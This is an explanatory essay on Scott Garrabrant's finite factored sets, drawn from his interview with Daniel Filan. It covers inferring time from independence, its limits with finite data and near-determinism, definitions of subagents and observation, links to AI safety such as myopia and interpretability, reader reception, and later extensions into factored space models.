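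Garrabrant pointed out that he claims only that independence implies the order, not that the order always produces an independence. That is true, but it doesn't explain why two equal rates should count as evidence when two medians don't. He added that general position depends on the kind of structure one has in mind. Equal rates are a fluke among causal graphs with an arrow from X to Y, but we should expect them among factored sets if X and V are the two factors. This seems right, but it means the researcher has to decide in advance which equalities need an explanation, and Garrabrant was hoping to need fewer such assumptions.

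Filan worried more generally that general position excludes every probability a computer could assign. If he is a computer, each of his probabilities is the output of some computation, and there are only countably many computations but uncountably many real numbers. General position does not exclude them all. The probabilities that a computer can output have measure zero, and so do the coincidences, but they are different sets. For a finite factored set, the coincidences are solutions to a finite number of polynomial equations, and many ordinary fractions avoid them, as 0.7 and 0.6 did in the two-bit example. The worry is more serious for reasoners who assign equal probabilities when they have no reason to prefer one possibility, because they will keep choosing numbers like one half and one quarter.

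Garrabrant proposes to fix this by adding a group of symmetries to the factored set, an idea he introduced to Filan as "formal but wrong". A symmetry may swap two factors or two parts of the same factor. For example, a symmetry that swaps heads and tails forces a coin to be fair. If the factors are the five bits of a string and we may swap any two positions, the bits must be independent and all have the same chance of being 1.

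Symmetry creates a difficulty because it is a new source of independence. For example, when two fair coins are flipped, how the first lands is independent of whether they match. The fundamental theorem no longer carries over, and a researcher who observes independence can't tell whether it comes from separate factors or from a symmetry. Garrabrant told Filan that, of the extensions he had listed, he was most likely to work on this one himself. In 2024, Garrabrant and colleagues still treated the independence in the coin example as an accident of the exact probabilities.

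### How much data

Although exact coincidences have measure zero, near-coincidences don't, and finite data can't distinguish the two. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026) raise this objection against standard methods for causal graphs in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*. In their example, a hidden variable makes two observed variables rise together, while one of the two also lowers the other. If these influences nearly cancel, the observed variables look independent despite the causal effect. For any sample size, the remaining correlation may be too small to detect.

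The objection applies to factored sets as well. If the second of two coins lands heads 51% of the time, the false independence disappears in theory, because the coins match 51% of the time when the first is heads and 49% of the time when it is tails. But it takes about 10,000 tosses of the pair before we can expect that gap to reach two standard errors. After Filan noted that he can't rerun his own life many times, Garrabrant said that the method makes most sense for trials that can be repeated "an obnoxious number of times". He also said that Pearl's method has the same limitation, and that the uses he has in mind for agents depend less on repetition.

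Soares and colleagues also discuss variables that nearly determine one another. If a treatment almost exactly copies a hidden cause, fixing the treatment almost fixes the hidden cause too, so a test that should reveal the confounding may not detect it. They propose using earlier randomized trials to learn how large an effect a weak correlation might conceal, instead of relying on exact independence.

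Near-determinism is also a problem for factored sets, as in the earlier example of the Go player's fallible predictions. If a coarse summary of a variable is wrong even once in a million cases, its history gains a factor for the error, so the summary no longer comes before that variable.

### Time or cause

Even when the inference works, it isn't clear what a researcher has learned. In the story of the envelopes, Alice's knowledge of three numbers is before Bob's knowledge of ten, whichever of them told the other. In the comments on MIRI's transcript, Paul Christiano agreed that "causal" is not quite the right word for this, but he thought the contents of three envelopes do seem to be upstream of the contents of ten. He added that if Alice could misread an envelope, what she perceives would no longer be strictly before what Bob perceives. Garrabrant said he endorsed this view, at least locally.

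Cousin_it raised stranger cases, in which Alice opens three envelopes and reports their contents to Bob, who then opens seven more. If Alice also opens a fourth envelope and keeps its contents secret, her knowledge is not before Bob's, because it depends on something his doesn't. If she later forgets what was in the fourth envelope, her knowledge becomes before his, as though forgetting had sent her back in time. Garrabrant accepted that time in his sense can disagree with physical time. He said that what Alice knows after forgetting is a coarser variable, and so a new one with its own place in the order.

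Cousin_it then asked what a scientist may conclude from learning that X is before Y. "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign," Garrabrant replied. He did offer some candidates:

- Someone reasoning about the situation is more likely to know X without Y than Y without X, because the usual ways of learning Y also provide enough information to work out X.
- Whatever is orthogonal to Y, and therefore useless for learning about it, is also orthogonal to X.
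- If X and Y are nodes in a causal graph that fits the data, with no deterministic links and no accidental independences, then a path of arrows leads from X to Y.

Only the last of these would help much with planning an experiment, but it assumes that the world has a suitable causal graph, which Garrabrant wanted to avoid assuming. The others are about information, and it is hard to see why they should be called time.

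A further difficulty is that many physical systems are reversible, so their initial and final states determine each other. Cousin_it asked why the final state shouldn't then supply the factors. Garrabrant answered with a system of two cells. At each step, one cell stays the same and the other is replaced by the XOR of the two. Suppose the cells start out independent, with a 70% chance of a 0 in the first and a 60% chance in the second. After one step, they are dependent, with the joint probabilities in the two-bit table, so the initial state stands out. (After two steps the cells return to their initial values, but Garrabrant counts these as the same variables as before.) If both cells start out fair, every step looks the same, so the initial state doesn't stand out.

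Cousin_it objected that a large system left alone for long enough becomes a "soup" where nothing is obviously correlated with anything else, so the late states would look like good factors too. Garrabrant replied that these independences are only approximate. This is fair in theory, but a researcher with finite data can't tell approximate independence from exact independence.

### Whether a computer can do it

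Garrabrant leaves open whether any algorithm can always decide if a given order follows from a given list. A computer could search ever larger models for one that fits the list but lacks the order. Finding one would show that the order does not follow. But if every fitting model so far had the order, the computer could never stop searching, because a larger one might lack it.

A limit on how large the models need to be is missing. Garrabrant noted in the comments that such a limit must exist for any finite set of outcomes. There are only finitely many possible patterns of which histories overlap, so beyond some size every model has the same pattern as a smaller one. But he didn't know how to compute the limit. The main text of the 2024 paper doesn't return to this question.

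One could also search for proofs like the one for the two bits. This would confirm some orders, and Garrabrant told Filan that somebody should be able to produce good examples that way. If a known set of rules could prove every order that follows, a computer could run both searches side by side, and one would always finish. Garrabrant has asked the closely related question of whether the basic rules of orthogonality are enough to characterize every complete list that some model fits.

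An algorithm might still be too slow to use. A complete list has an entry for every choice of two partitions and a third to condition on. Two bits have 15 partitions, so the list has 3,375 entries. Three bits have eight outcomes and 4,140 partitions, so the list has about 71 billion entries.

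## What it was meant to do for agents and AI safety, and what came of it

Garrabrant's main purpose was to replace the graphs that people draw of agents, which have no good way to include a coarser description of the same agent. He was less interested in inferring order from data, and near the end of the interview he told Filan that he didn't plan to work with probability very much in future. He had extracted the combinatorial part of independence, meaning the facts about which questions share which factors, so that he could work without probabilities.

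### From Cartesian frames to orthogonality

Finite factored sets grew out of Cartesian frames, a model of agents that Garrabrant finished in 2020. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of things an agent might do, a set of ways the environment might be, and a function that assigns a world to each pair. Suppose a gardener waters the plants or doesn't, it rains or it doesn't, and the plants survive if they get any water. The frame assigns one of two outcomes, the plants surviving or dying, to each of the four pairs.

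Garrabrant had wanted to derive things that other models take as basic, including time. When he finished, he felt that he should also derive the function at the center of his own model. A function is a relation between pairs and worlds, with the condition that each pair goes with exactly one world. Using pairs also implicitly assumes that one can change what the gardener does without changing the weather, and vice versa. He wanted to state this assumption explicitly as a condition too.

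Garrabrant began with partitions that, as he put it to Filan, don't step on each other's toes, because every answer to one is compatible with every answer to the other. In the plane, for example, left or right is compatible with above or below because all four quadrants exist. Orthogonality also requires that we can change one answer without changing the other. If we toss two coins, "is the first coin heads?" and "do the coins match?" are compatible in every combination, but they aren't orthogonal, because turning over the first coin changes whether they match. The factors make precise what it means to change one answer and leave the other alone.

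Garrabrant points out in his 2021 paper that a model with two factors is nearly a Cartesian frame. In the gardener example, the factors are the gardener's choice and the weather, and a function maps their four combinations to the two outcomes. The model lacks only a label showing which factor is the agent. Garrabrant thinks finite factored sets have a meaningful notion of time and Cartesian frames mostly don't.

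### A team with one official channel

Filan thought the most interesting part of Cartesian frames was its account of subagents, and asked what had become of it. In the old framework, C is a subagent of D if every map of a certain kind from C to the world passes through D. In Garrabrant's translation, C is the partition for the smaller agent's choices, D is the partition for the larger agent's output, and W is whatever we care about in the world. C is then a subagent of D, with respect to W, if C is orthogonal to W given D.

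His example is a team that argues on an internal platform and deals with the world only through official statements. Once someone knows the statements, learning what one member said internally doesn't help them predict the world any better. For instance, suppose Ann and Ben each vote on a product, the team announces a launch only if both vote yes, and sales depend on the announcement and the state of the market. If there is no launch, Ann's and Ben's votes are entangled, since they can't both have voted yes. But sales then depend at most on the market, so Ann's vote is orthogonal to them, and she is a subagent of the team. If she also tells a journalist how she voted, and we care about what the newspaper prints, she is no longer a subagent.

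Whether C is a subagent of D depends on the choice of W. If W includes every detail of the world, C is a subagent of D only when D determines C completely, so a subagent is a component of the larger agent. Any two partitions then have a superagent, which is their common refinement. With a coarser W, a subagent can have private thoughts that never reach the output.

Garrabrant pointed out that C and W can swap places in this definition, which they couldn't in the old one. If Ann is a subagent of the team with respect to sales, then sales are a subagent of the team with respect to Ann. Filan called the swap "kind of strange". He suggested that not every partition should count as an agent, and that restricting which ones do might break the symmetry. Garrabrant agreed that it could, but saw no good reason to want a restriction, because he was trying to avoid deciding what counts as an agent.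 He had acknowledged, though, that the translation may have lost something.

The definition of a subagent is probably too broad. A coin tossed on Mars, which affects neither the team nor its sales, is orthogonal to the sales given the team's announcement, so it also counts as a subagent of the team. The definition is a good test of whether someone has an unofficial channel to the outcome, but it doesn't test whether they belong to the team.

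### What an agent observes

Garrabrant's definition of observation is more careful. Let A be the agent's choice, E an event, and W again what the agent cares about. A observes E with respect to W if:

- A is orthogonal to whether E happens, and
- A is orthogonal to W given that E doesn't happen.

This means that the agent can safely choose as though E had happened, even if it hasn't, because the choice can't affect whether E happens and makes no difference to anything important if E doesn't happen.

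In the comments on MIRI's transcript, Garrabrant gives the example of an agent that sees a coin land and then raises its left or right hand. The factors are the coin, what the agent would do on heads, and what it would do on tails. W records how the coin landed and which hand went up, but not what the agent would have done otherwise. If the coin lands tails, the plan for heads has no effect on W, so the plan for heads observes heads. Likewise, the plan for tails observes tails. An agent observes a whole variable, such as the coin, if its choice is orthogonal to the variable and splits into pieces like these, one for each value. If the agent can only pick left or right before the toss, its choice doesn't split this way, so it doesn't observe the coin.

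Two puzzles from decision theory show where the conditions fail. In Gary Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and Omega has filled the large one only if it predicted that the agent would leave the small one. By Garrabrant's definition, an agent that sees the money doesn't observe that the box is full, because its choice helps determine whether the box is full. The agent is nevertheless tempted to treat the contents as settled and take both boxes.

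The other puzzle is Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin and on tails asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent a much larger sum, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails. The agent's choice doesn't affect the coin, but it does affect how much Omega pays in the worlds where the coin landed heads. So the agent doesn't observe tails either, even though it can see the coin.

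Garrabrant calls this "very updateless". An updateless agent chooses a policy by how well it does across all the possibilities, including those the agent's observations have since ruled out. People who would keep their $100 may feel that the definition assumes they are wrong, but they can express their view in it. If they care only about what happens on tails, then W is the same in every heads world, the second condition holds, and they do observe tails. The definition therefore leaves open whether to pay and turns the disagreement into one about what to care about, which seems like progress.

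The paper has a related idea for counterfactuals. Suppose two coins match and someone asks what would have happened if they hadn't. The question is ambiguous, because turning over either coin would make them differ. Garrabrant calls a partition counterfactable if it is as fine as all the factors in its history taken together, which removes this ambiguity. "Do they match?" is not counterfactable in this sense. But if we care only about a prize that depends on whether the coins match, which coin we turn over doesn't matter, and the question is counterfactable relative to the prize. This plausibly explains why only some counterfactuals feel clear.

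### Agency as time travel

None of these definitions identifies an agent, and Garrabrant told Filan that he felt more confused about how to identify one than he had before factored sets. He used to say that "agency is time travel", because an agent lets the future affect the past by modelling it, as when a person drives to the shop because of the meal they will eat later. But he had built the new theory of time so that such behaviour would no longer look like time travel, and the slogan lost its meaning.

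Garrabrant hoped to rescue it with conditional time. X is before Y given an event if the history of Y given that event contains the history of X given that event. The order can change with what we condition on, so perhaps agents are things whose internal order of time tends to differ from the order in physics. He called this a vague hope, and in the paper he is unsure whether conditional time has any philosophical importance.

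Disagreement alone can't be enough for agency, because very simple devices have it. One such device has two coins, a switch and a lamp. The lamp shows how the first coin landed if the switch is up, and whether the coins match if it is down. The lamp's history contains both coins and the switch, so "do they match?" is strictly before the lamp. Given that the switch is up, the lamp's history is only the first coin, so the lamp is strictly before "do they match?". The order reverses even though nothing in the device resembles a goal. A definition of agency would need to say which reversals count, and Garrabrant didn't propose one.

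### The case for reducing AI risk

When Filan asked how this work might reduce existential risk from AI, Garrabrant said most of the benefit would come from being less confused about agency, and that he goes back and forth on how useful that is. Sometimes he thinks he should do something else, and at other times he looks at a more practical safety question and finds that the same confusions hinder it.

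Garrabrant's example was myopia, which Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had been studying. A myopic system optimizes for what is near and doesn't plan far ahead, which might make it safer. Garrabrant said that trying to work out what this means made him want a better notion of time and of the boundary between an agent and its environment. Filan asked why physical time wouldn't do, since one could simply want a system that cares only about the next ten seconds. Garrabrant replied that we can't tell whether a system is optimizing for the next ten seconds, because in general we can't tell what it is optimizing for. That is true, but it is a separate problem that a new theory of time wouldn't solve. Garrabrant then partly withdrew the example, saying that the thought he had been remembering was about counterfactuals and the agent's boundary, and that he had brought in time only while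 explaining it.

Garrabrant said the strongest case he could make was that factored sets are also a theory of which concepts are good. The evidence for this is the grue example, where statistics favour colour over grueness. Someone overseeing an AI system would like to know which concepts it uses, and if single neurons are grue-like, as he suspected, they are the wrong place to look for them.

Filan objected that inferring which concepts are good is "a related, but different problem" from inferring which ones a system is using. For example, suppose colour and number are independent in the data, and someone trains a network to sort symbols into grue and bleen. Garrabrant's method would pick out colour and number as primitive, whatever goes on inside the network. The network might compute grueness from them or in some other way, and we can't determine which from the statistics of the symbols.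 Garrabrant answered that the computation itself may have a preferred set of factors. This is possible, but finding them would require applying the method to the network's internal states, and he didn't expect anyone to apply his mathematics there directly.

Filan was still sympathetic, because he found the existing methods for this problem "kind of hacky". Chris Olah and collaborators had used non-negative matrix factorization, a way of breaking a table of numbers into simpler patterns, to find important combinations of neurons. As far as Filan could tell, they used it because it worked fairly well, not because of any theory. Other researchers listed concepts in advance and tested whether single neurons or random combinations matched the list better, which assumes that the researchers already know which concepts exist. Garrabrant thought he had at least a proof of concept for getting "blue"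 out of raw data. He had stumbled on it while working on agents, and he took that as a reason to keep working so abstractly.

Another hoped-for use involved logical induction, earlier MIRI work that Garrabrant had helped to develop. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. His colleague Abram Demski was building on it, but Garrabrant felt that it rested on a notion of time he didn't yet understand. One might use factored sets to infer from these probabilities which mathematical facts come before others. But the paper describes a serious obstacle. Inference breaks down when two yes-or-no statements look like independent fair coins, which makes all four combinations of answers equally likely, and Garrabrant expected logical induction to produce such cases often.

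### How readers received it

In its July newsletter, MIRI (2021) called finite factored sets one of its largest results to date. Most of the discussion was about the talk, not the interview. On the Alignment Forum, where MIRI's researchers post much of their work, the talk has 70 comments and the episode has two. LessWrong featured both. Ben Pace, who announced that the talk had been chosen, wrote that to the best of his understanding it made "substantive improvements on the Pearlian paradigm". The episode won praise mainly as an explanation, and one listener said Filan's example of the plane finally made clear what a finite factored set was.

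In the comments on MIRI's transcript, Paul Christiano wrote that a causal graph already has a hidden noise variable behind each node. Factored sets, he said, keep the independent noise, drop the graph, and let everything we observe be any function of the noise. He thought history was the most natural way to recover something like causal structure in such a model, and couldn't think of another good option. Given that the fundamental theorem holds, he was inclined to accept the framework as a good generalization of Pearl's, unless someone found a case where the definitions felt wrong.

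Christiano liked the presentation less. The name draws attention to the factoring of sets, which he considered "basically a red herring", and he would have understood the idea faster if Garrabrant had presented it with variables. Garrabrant admitted that his surprise at the missing integer sequence had biased both the name and the talk. He wrote that he might start Christiano's way for researchers who infer causal structure from data, but he would still end by discarding the graphs.

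Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, reviewed the whole series of posts in his Alignment Newsletter that September. He connected the work to deep learning, where networks learn their own features from data, while standard causal inference needs someone to supply the features. One of his examples is a menu of chai, Caesar salad, lasagna, lava cake, Sprite and strawberry sorbet. We can factor it by type of food and temperature, or by first letter and number of words. He suggested that the better choice depends on what we want to know, such as whether something needs a glass. Shah was more relaxed about this than Garrabrant, who hoped the data would decide. After explaining the mathematics, Shah returned to the applications that had motivated it and wrote, "Well, we actually haven't done that yet", though he made an exception for a few examples of causal inference.

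More than a year after the talk, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reviewed it for the site's retrospective on the posts of 2021. He had thought about finite factored sets a good deal but kept going back to Pearl's diagrams. He wasn't sure why, but put it down partly to his dislike of combinatorics. Garrabrant had told Filan something similar in 2021. When he thought about one of his own examples of inferring time, he still saw a graph in his head, which he took as a bad sign, though not a very bad one for such a new idea. If both men still think in graphs, the framework has not yet replaced graphs in the use Garrabrant cared about most.

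### What people built on it

Much of the early follow-up explained the theory. Filan posted two worked examples of conditional orthogonality in the first week of July 2021, according to the list of posts that accompanies MIRI's work on the subject. Thomas Kehrenberg tried the theory on toy examples, and Wache's illustrated introduction followed in December 2022. When a newsletter described Wache's post as a step towards more interpretable AI, she objected that she wouldn't say finite factored sets are about interpretability. She saw their main appeal as a new language for causality, and through it for embedded agents and decision theory.

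A few people extended the theory. Garrabrant returned to counterfactuals in a 2022 post, *Counterfactability*, and a writer called Diffractor took up the infinite case in *Countably Factored Spaces*. The infinite case matters because Garrabrant also hoped to apply the theory to physics. An arrow in a causal graph runs from a direct cause to its effect, but in continuous time there is always another moment in between, so nothing has a direct cause. The theory's notion of "before" avoids this problem because it works like "ancestor" rather than "parent".

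In July 2023 Matthias Mayer posted a reformulation of the theory, and the following year he and Wache joined Garrabrant and three others on the paper about factored space models. The paper adopts much of what Christiano had recommended. Garrabrant and colleagues start with several independent background variables and take every combination of their values as the set of possibilities, rather than starting with a set and dividing it up. Partitions become random variables, and orthogonality becomes "structural independence". The paper opens with the limits of causal graphs, which is where a statistician would want to begin.

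The paper also compares the theory with causal abstraction, an established approach to systems that people describe at several levels. For example, a gas has a temperature, which is a function of the energies of all its particles. In causal abstraction, the particles and the temperature belong to separate causal models connected by a transformation. In a factored space model, they are variables on the same set of possibilities, so one can ask directly whether the temperature is independent of another variable or comes before it. The framework's developers have worked out this use further than any other, and it addresses Garrabrant's original complaint about abstraction.

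The paper mostly drops the agents. The three contributions it lists are the models, structural independence, and the theorem that generalizes d-separation. Subagents, observation and conflicting orders of time are not among them. Garrabrant and colleagues write that causal abstraction has already been used to interpret neural networks and that they are interested in using their own ideas the same way, but "we do not develop this here".
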